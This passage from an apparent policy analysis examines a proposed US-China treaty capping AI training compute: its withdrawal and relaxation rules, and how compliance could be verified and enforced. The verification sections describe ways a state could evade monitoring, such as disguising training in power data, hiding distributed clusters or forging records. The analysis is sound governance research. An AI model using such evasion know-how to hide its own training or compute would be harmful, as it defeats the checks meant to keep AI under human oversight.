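The United States would give up its lead, which Finke puts at about seven months, and its companies would have to stop building more capable general models. Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese on-site inspector, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's run one-hundredth the size of the ceiling. In exchange, Washington would get some assurance that China was not catching up in secret. American companies would also keep their chips, which make up most of the world's supply.

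China would give up its chance to catch up in exchange for a vote equal to America's and easier access to chips. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in November 2026, whereas the draft presumes approval for chip sales between members. China's right to buy would still be limited, because the United States could veto any approval by the technical body. Sales of chipmaking equipment would have no presumption of approval and would need the Council's consensus.

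The research ban leaves open whether a country may catch up to chipmaking methods already used elsewhere, which matters greatly to Beijing. If a Chinese company learned to make chips as well as TSMC already does, China would regard this as catching up, while the United States could call it a forbidden advance in manufacturing. Negotiators would have to settle this beforehand.

The draft would therefore leave the United States and China with equal votes but very unequal hardware. China might find this inequality easier to accept than Japan found the naval ratio of the 1920s, because Japan had no veto over how the American navy used its ships. But China would still need American permission to expand its chip industry with foreign machines.

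### A slow start and milder versions

Scher and colleagues sketch a five-stage route, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warn each other before very large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways of checking compliance. The treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. In the fifth, they would work on the problems that make superintelligence unsafe.

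The incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 would belong in the second stage. The reported understanding on human control of military AI resembles the declarations in the first stage. But neither government has offered to report its data centres or training runs to the other, the early-stage measure that would make later limits possible.

Other proposals are less restrictive. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Such constraints could still allow developers to build more capable models if they follow the agreed process, whereas MIRI's ceiling is meant to prevent anyone from building them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty, with oversight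 above a compute threshold and a pause if the risks prove unacceptable.

Rules about process should stay effective longer than a limit on the number of operations, because a duty to test a model does not weaken when algorithms improve. They would also cost companies far less. But they require somebody to decide whether a model's risks are unacceptable when it is already partly or fully trained. Scher and colleagues think this is too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, and once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as its training.

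### Why a fixed cap loosens

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft calls limits on large training runs "a solid start", but they would not be enough, mainly because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and co-authors, 2025) puts the factor at about six.

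At the higher rate of sixfold a year, an unchanged cap would allow 36 times as much effective compute after two years. A training run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would then achieve what takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ today. To hold capability steady, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to about 2.8 × 10²². They would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips, because after about a year and a half one H100 could do the training that had needed sixteen.

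In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another reason for doubting high caps, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a treaty with that ceiling would not have restricted them. The draft's ceiling is a hundred times lower, but at a sixfold yearly gain developers would make up the difference in about two and a half years.

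An older draft, *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also started with a ban above 10²⁴ operations and regulation from 10²¹. Each operation now achieves more, so the same figure in a newer proposal is a looser limit.

The research ban in Article VIII is supposed to slow this drift, and the draft's success would depend heavily on it. Even slow progress would undermine a treaty that lasts for decades. If secret or accidental discoveries made training only 20% more efficient each year, it would be 38 times more efficient after twenty years, a gain slightly larger than two years of progress at the sixfold annual rate.

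The parties could also lower the cap over time. The technical body would test models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to see whether they were becoming more capable, and its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. But the tighter limits would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved them, so either government could let them lapse if it thought they hurt it more than its rival.

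Limits on capability would avoid the problem. Finke suggests, for example, restricting any system that can, on its own, copy itself or carry out cyberattacks of a certain strength. Scher and colleagues would also prefer limits of this kind, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but inspectors can apply it in advance.

### When the limits would loosen

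The MIRI treaty would have no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting its limits: years of success in solving problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. The treaty's articles contain none of these conditions. The Council would loosen the limits when both its members agreed.

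In July 2026 Finke examined how a treaty could do better. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign a treaty capping training compute, and that the cap rises in steps as the parties meet a "relaxation condition". Earlier treaties offer little guidance, because none of the ones Finke surveyed, from the naval limits of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, includes a test for whether it has achieved its purpose and can end.

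Finke judges conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the parties have met the condition. Sovereignty is how much authority the condition leaves to each state, and precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before. If governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, Finke would give accuracy the most weight, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

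| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed time limit** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **Progress in preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Criteria to be settled later** | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |
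| **No AI incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI, scores best on accuracy, but it is hard to test. Finke considers asking a council of experts whether development is safe, but governments may not want to hand them that decision. A narrower test might require a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In an experiment Finke describes, testers attacked a system for a total of 3,000 hours, and none succeeded on all ten harmful tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened its limits too soon.

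Counting incidents looks simpler, but anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose, and lawyers may disagree about whether to blame the AI system or its user. The AI Risk Repository, a database, attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. Finke's high rating for verifiability therefore seems too high. Few or no incidents under a cap would also be weak evidence of what would happen once the cap rose.

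Making a joint global project a condition for lifting the limits would let governments balance safety against speed without fearing competitors. But if a particular state had to take part, it could keep the limits in place by staying out.

Finke's recommendation combines several of these approaches. The limits would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out conditions for loosening them. Those conditions would have to address catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke uses the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a model, but would impose the limits at once because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion. Only the conditions for loosening them would be left for later.

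Five years is a sensible period for research, but a long time to leave a compute cap unchanged. If developers kept improving algorithms, the effective limit would rise 243-fold over that period if efficiency tripled each year, and almost 7,800-fold if it grew sixfold each year. Finke's timetable would therefore need the research restrictions in the MIRI draft or a cap that fell regularly. Finke acknowledges that, with a known end date, developers who expected no renewal could also spend the last years preparing to race.

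### Leaving early

Most treaties also let a member leave before the others are ready to end them, though the required notice varies a good deal. Finke gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires only three.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the state cite "extraordinary events"? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | Two years | No | Japan |
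| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Three months | Yes | North Korea (disputed) |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** | Six months | Yes | United States |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Three months | Yes | Nobody |
| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 90 days | Yes | Nobody |
| **Paris Agreement** | One year, after three years in force | No | United States |
| **MIRI draft** | Twelve months | Yes | – |
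| **Finke's proposal** | Four months | Yes | – |

North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little time a notice period can provide. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It blamed American hostility and an IAEA resolution. Many members do not accept that it left lawfully, but it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty could close this loophole by requiring a state that suspends its notice to give the full notice again if it later decides to leave.

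The United States followed the rules when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that restricted defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, saying that the treaty hindered efforts to protect Americans from missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Russia could not appeal to anyone, because the treaty let each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The MIRI draft uses almost the same words, and a government that had gained a decisive advantage in AI could use them to withdraw just as easily.

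Scher and colleagues try to discourage withdrawal differently, by requiring a departing state to surrender or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment during the twelve months' notice. For the United States, this would mean giving up most of the world's AI compute. After leaving, a state would still face enforcement by the other members if it began dangerous work. But a government would most likely leave because it wanted to use those chips, so it would have little reason to leave lawfully instead of breaking the treaty. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

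Finke wants a shorter notice period for the opposite reason, to keep members from falling behind an outsider. Suppose a country that never signed obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre will take twelve months, but the record for a frontier site is about four months. A member that gives four months' notice on the day the outsider starts building can therefore exceed the cap as soon as the outsider is ready.

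On that reasoning, four months is the longest notice a member could safely accept, and even that is safe only if the member notices the construction immediately. A member that noticed after two months would remain bound for two months after the outsider had finished. If construction were faster, the notice would have to be shorter. Finke's four months is already shorter than the notice in most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

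### Objections

The most obvious drawback is that a treaty would delay the good that more capable AI could do. Finke assumes that unrestricted development would substantially raise economic growth for a sustained period, and the MIRI draft would postpone most of that growth. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with damage to the AI industry and financial markets, because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They point out that governments take strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as those from nuclear power.

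Expert opinion gives this argument some support, but less than the 10% figure suggests. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, so most put the chance below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% might still favour a treaty, but would probably want a milder or shorter one.

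Scher and colleagues agree that a pause of perhaps five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to help with it, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build.

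The objection that governments lack the political will is harder to answer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, wrote before the September 2026 talks that nobody should expect them to produce a treaty, although it urged both governments to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could make a state much more powerful. MIRI replies that it is in no country's interest to build superhuman machines that then go rogue. That reply would not persuade a government that expected to keep control of its machines.

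Scher and colleagues believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, and want to have measures ready for that moment. Preparing a text takes little effort. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher cautions against taking comfort from older treaties, because governments have done similar things before only "to some extent" and the proposal is not "a super normal thing". Waiting makes the treaty harder to apply, as chips spread to more places and governments gain reasons to build secret data centres.

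Critics also worry about surveillance and lasting control. The draft would concentrate chips in monitored sites, let officials track researchers and give two governments power over a technology that everyone uses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these powers could be abused but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If superintelligence is far off, the world would live under surveillance for many years before the treaty prevented any harm.

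The rules for ending the treaty could make this control permanent. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to loosen them, so either could keep them in force long after the danger had passed, perhaps to preserve its position. Under Finke's proposal, the limits would instead lapse after five years unless the parties agreed on new conditions or an extension, so one major power could end them by refusing both, even if superintelligence were still unsafe. Finke suggests letting a chosen group of parties approve the next phase, which would stop a single objector from blocking it. But the United States and China would both insist on belonging to that group, and probably on having a veto within it.

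## How could each side check that the other complies?

In an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. A Chinese leader would have the same worry about the United States. Each would want evidence that the other had paused, but an inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools.

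### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose a state claims that all its AI chips are in declared data centres, that it has trained no model above an agreed size, that it has deployed only an approved model, and that this model passed certain safety tests. Serial numbers and delivery records help with the first claim but not with the others. To check the size of a training run, inspectors need to know how many chips it used and for how long. To check what is deployed, they need evidence linking the answers users receive to a particular model. They can repeat a safety test, but they must be sure they are testing the model people use.

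Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheat will look for the violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of false reports about declared data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, a government that meant to cheat would build a hidden one, and its chance of being caught would be 20% however good the other checks were.

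### Tracking the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because very few companies make the chips. Inspectors would count existing chips when the treaty began and follow each new one from the factory to a declared site.

The first count of chips would be the hard part. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. If those million chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and ran together at 40% of their rated speed, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about seven hours. The chips are probably scattered among many owners, but a small fraction would be enough to break a low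 cap.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes checks for American export controls that could also work for a treaty. It rates paperwork as the least effective, because companies can forge documents. A better check is to pick chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had smuggled a chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time.

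Inspectors could also locate a chip by timing its reply to a message from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds came from at most 300 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing software to do this. The software cannot locate a chip that is switched off, and a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could send the reply from another device. China would presumably also object to relying on servers run by Nvidia.

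### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can reveal large data centres without the host's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips, because sites of that size need conspicuous cooling equipment. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since a site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A classifier built by Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one.

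Electricity records may reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses have such a steady load. British Columbia provides a good precedent. Cannabis growers there were stealing power at some 4,000 sites, each using about as much as a 16-chip cluster. The electricity company compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers paid for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

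A state that cheated more carefully would hide chips behind a factory's electricity meter. It could also use distributed training, in which many small clusters each train a copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts, but finding one cluster would be enough to expose the scheme. If the state had 100 hidden clusters and inspectors visited a random 3% of possible hosts, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 3% if there were only one cluster.

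Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, roughly 30,000 a year. A national agency could manage that, but it is about ten times as many field checks as the IAEA makes worldwide. National officials would therefore have to do most of the work, and the other side would need a way to check on them. The other side would also need to trust the electricity data, which the government under suspicion might control. Parshall does not consider chips that run on off-grid power.

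### Looking inside a data centre

Once inspectors have found a data centre, its power use can help them work out what it is doing. In ordinary large-scale training, chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

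Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to disguise training. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, beat their method. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise also took 93% to 267% more compute.

These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data, and other programs with a similar pattern of power use would also be flagged. A power meter would be most useful at a site whose operator had promised only to run finished models. Where some training is allowed, inspectors must also find out how large each training run was.

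Each side needs records to check that the other complies. Small devices called network taps can copy a sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors can compare the sample with the operator's account. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors can also re-run randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they get the same results.

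The chips could also keep the records themselves. "Secure boot" prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and "confidential computing" seals off a calculation so that the chip's owner can't read it or tamper with it. Together they could let a chip sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. This would give the most detailed view of any method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features. If inspectors found a flaw they could not repair, replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

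### One data centre under a training cap

Suppose states A and B now both accept a cap of 10²⁵ operations on any training run. B declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s and registers the chips' serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery records. A compares these with the manufacturer's sales records. Before inspectors visit, B also names the people who will accompany them.

On arrival, the inspectors check those people's identities and examine a random sample of chips. If 5% of the chips are missing or fake, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are, the chance falls to 63%. The inspectors also have to make sure the equipment works. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool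 inspectors, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

The next step is what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips provide 21.6 million hours of chip time. A training run that reached the cap would take about 7 million of those hours at 40% of the chips' rated speed. B reports several smaller training runs and a large amount of work for customers. If the inspectors can confirm 18 million hours of this reported use, the remaining 3.6 million are about half of what a forbidden run would need. If they can confirm only 14 million, the remaining 7.6 million would be enough for one.

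To confirm the hours, B copies its code, data and saved model snapshots to a small "trusted cluster". A supplies the computers and guards them against tampering, while B controls the building and everything that leaves it. The computers rerun randomly chosen parts of B's work and compare the results with B's records. B might be able to invent records that pass this test without having done the work, so A needs further tests for forgery. Power readings help show whether the chips did anything else.

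From the inspectors' report, A learns how many working chips B has, whether each declared run stayed below the cap, and whether there was enough unexplained time for another run. B's model weights, code and training data stay in the cluster. A cryptographic method described in Lawfare would also limit what A learns. B would run an agreed program on its private data and give A only the result and proof that B used the right program and data. With either method, A still learns the data centre's location and capacity, and would learn from repeated reports how busy it is.

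Even if B's report is honest, the inspectors must add up the unexplained hours across all of B's sites. If B has ten such data centres and each leaves 3.6 million hours unexplained, the total is enough for five forbidden runs. The chips could also complete a run at the cap in 29 days, so an inspector who came once a quarter might arrive two months too late. A would need meters and taps that report continuously, with visits to check that nobody had interfered with them.

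### Deployed models and safety tests

A trusted cluster could also test B's models for dangerous abilities and release little more than a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. To show that B deployed the model that passed, the chips could sign a certificate linking each answer to that model.

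Accounting for every copy of a model is much harder. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. They also warn that the science of testing is at an early stage. Inspectors might prove that B ran the agreed test on the right model and still not know whether the model was safe.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

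People can also reveal a breach that equipment misses. An engineer might know about a secret training run even if the meters showed nothing unusual. Baker and colleagues list six separate layers of verification: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, national intelligence, features built into chips, network taps, and physical sensors such as power meters. Each could in principle check every part of an agreement, so together they would provide largely independent checks.

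A secret violation is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each participant had a 1% chance of reporting it and they decided independently, a project with 200 participants would have an 87% chance of exposure, while one with 20 would have an 18% chance. The real odds would depend on how loyal or frightened those people were. A treaty would need to let them report privately and protect them and their families, which would be especially difficult in a state that punishes contact with foreign officials.

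### How soon could the methods be ready?

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspections** | Possible now | Staged equipment, exposure of secrets |
| **Satellites** | In use now | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| **Whistleblowers and interviews** | Little preparation needed | Loyal or frightened staff |
| **Timing a chip's replies** | About a year | Chips that are switched off, stolen keys |
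| **Power meters that recognise training** | Tested in simulation | Other work with the same rhythm |
| **Secure processors added to existing chips** | Under two years for one design | Tampering |
| **Taps and re-running in a trusted cluster** | Pilot projects under way | Forged records, a cluster both sides must trust |
| **Certificates signed by chips** | Limited versions exist; secure ones could take years | Hacking, distrust of the manufacturer |

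Scher and Thiergart expect that most of the methods they studied would need years of research, but argue that closer physical access can often make up for missing technology. Two governments that wanted an agreement immediately could station inspectors and cameras in each other's data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, estimates that a serious effort could make rules on AI in data centres verifiable within a few years. It predicts much less progress on verifying AI on mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. The understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be one of these harder cases, since nobody can tell from a drone's appearance whether a human will approve its targets.

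### The US-China paper and calls for research

On 24 November 2026, twelve authors from China, the United States and elsewhere published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. It draws lessons from past cooperation, examines how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

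Shih and colleagues say the available mechanisms vary in maturity, and they call for more research, testing and consultation with governments and companies before anyone settles on practical arrangements. The paper binds neither the Chinese nor the American government, but it may be most valuable for showing that researchers from both countries can agree on what the problem is, including the need for research that both sides trust. Each government would have good reason to suspect a monitoring device designed only by the other side. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties use the same simple designs, publish them, and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden functions.

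Work on verification can start before a treaty exists, as it did for nuclear testing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. A similar effort for AI would have to move much faster.

Support for this research has grown inside the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two early projects. Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs AI work on a rack of Nvidia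 H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Lucid has promised to publish the failures too, which is especially useful because both firms stand to gain if governments spend more on verification.

### Can imperfect checks be enough?

Daley thinks that the conflict between inspection and secrecy could make an agreement harder to reach even as monitoring improves. A government that fears revealing a laboratory's schedule, or how quickly it could mobilise computing power, will release less data. The other side is then less certain and asks for more access, which makes the first government more fearful. Better AI analysis would worsen the problem because it could extract secrets from data that seemed harmless when inspectors collected them.

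Technical work alone cannot determine how much certainty is enough. Early in 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

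The usual reply is that methods that are unreliable alone can be reliable together. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% of them. This argument is strong when applied to declared data centres, where inspectors could combine power readings, network taps, re-run calculations and interviews, but weaker when applied to hidden ones. Most of the extra checks would not help there, because a meter at a declared site cannot detect chips that never went to it, though whistleblowers and spies might still expose a hidden site.

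A lower cap is therefore harder to verify. Parshall calculates that a secret run of 10²⁷ operations, completed within two years, would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only around fifty American industrial sites use enough power to hide that, and inspectors could visit all of them. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 200 to 400 chips, depending on how efficiently they ran. Satellites would not find them, so inspectors would have to rely on chip tracking, electricity records and informants. But a high cap permits more dangerous models, and governments would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits fall.

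The two governments could begin with a less demanding agreement. Daley considers one under which each would declare very large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without promising to stop. A mistake would do less harm than under a cap, because neither side would have given up development while its rival secretly continued. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. For AI, that could mean a chip registry, regular inspections of the largest data centres and a joint testing programme. Chip tracking is especially urgent, because inspectors may later have to search ordinary-looking buildings for any chips that disappear before the registry opens.

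## What happens when a party breaks the agreement?

Suppose states A and B have accepted a cap of 10²⁵ operations on any training run, and A's inspectors find an apparent violation in one of B's data centres. B may honestly read the treaty differently, for instance by counting two linked training runs separately when A counts them as one. It may have broken a rule slightly, by exceeding the cap by 3% or declaring some chips a month late. Or it may have decided to build a model so powerful that A could never punish B.

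If the parties honestly disagree about what the agreement requires, they need an interpretation, which can take weeks. A small breach calls for a correction and perhaps a modest penalty. A harsher response would be a mistake, partly because inspectors sometimes raise false alarms. If the chance of a false alarm were 1% each month and a party ended the treaty at the first alarm, the treaty would have a 45% chance of ending by mistake within five years.

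If a party breaks the agreement to seek a decisive advantage quickly, the others have much less time to respond. A million H100 chips could reach the training cap within hours and complete a run a hundred times larger than the cap in about a month. Scher and colleagues note that if states dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their draft treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models, and it therefore depends on quick detection and enforcement.

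A cannot be sure what B intends, so it would help to tie the speed of its response to B's conduct. If B answers questions and leaves the power meters running, A can wait. If B expels the inspectors, it should expect a response within hours, whatever explanation it gives.

### The ladder of responses

| Response | Who decides | How fast it works | Cost to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Consultation and expert findings** | The parties, then a council or panel | Days to weeks | Little, apart from the delay |
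| **Suspending one's own duties** | The injured party | Three months' notice by default, less if urgent | Loses what remained of the bargain |
| **Cutting off chips or AI services** | Governments of supplier countries | Services at once, chips over years | Lost sales |
| **Sanctions** | Single governments or the UN Security Council | Weeks to impose, often years to have an effect | Lost trade |
| **Halting data centres** | Whoever holds the switches | Minutes, if the hardware works | Exposure to the same power |
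| **Force** | Usually one government | Hours or days, if prepared | Possible war |

Under Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

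These deadlines are admirably short, but the United States and China could also use their Council vetoes to block findings of a breach. The procedure would therefore be effective only against smaller members, and not against the two governments that matter most.

An injured party can act without the Council by suspending its own duties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally requires three months' notice, with an exception for special urgency. But the injured party would do better to withhold chips or services than to lift its own cap, because lifting the cap would add to the danger.

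A supplier can switch off a rented AI service immediately, but a chip it has already delivered will keep working for years. A government that doubted its partner might therefore offer rented computing power instead of chips. Cutting off supply is also a one-sided remedy, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute and China could do them little harm by withholding chips or services. China would have to rely on other sanctions, suspending its own duties, or the more drastic responses.

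### How snapback worked against Iran

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 shows how negotiators can stop an accused state's friends from blocking sanctions. Iran agreed with six major powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The American ambassador, quoted in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), said Iran would remove two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98% of its enriched uranium.

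Imposing UN sanctions normally takes nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Russia or China could therefore have protected Iran if it cheated. The deal's "snapback" procedure made the return of sanctions the default:

1. A party that had a complaint took it to a joint commission for 15 days. Ministers, an advisory board or both then had another 15 days, and the commission had up to five days to consider the board's opinion.
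2. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
3. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted.
4. If it passed none, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Any permanent member could veto the resolution in the third step, so Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions on its own. The procedure took up to 65 days unless the parties extended it. In 65 days, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could complete two training runs at A and B's cap.

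The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. Britain, France and Germany (the E3) opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. They did not notify the Security Council until 28 August 2025, less than two months before their right to do so would expire. By then Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, according to the E3 (2025), and Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites.

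The E3 offered to postpone snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Iran did not meet these terms. On 19 September, four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted and nine voted against (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

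Snapback did what its designers intended, but Iran still did not comply. One reason may be that snapback could only restore all the old sanctions at once, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would then stop keeping its own promises. This gave the E3 good reason to save the measure for last, and they waited more than five years while Iran's stockpile grew. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that Iran moved to suspend its latest inspection agreement with the IAEA after the sanctions returned. The bombing had already damaged relations, so it is hard to tell how much snapback contributed to that move.

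Snapback could restore the sanctions but not the cooperation needed to enforce them. Russia and China deny that it ever took legal effect, and the Council's permanent members were still arguing about this in June 2026 (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). A panel of experts was supposed to report violations, but the Council never approved its members. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven Council members supported (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). Inspectors still could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

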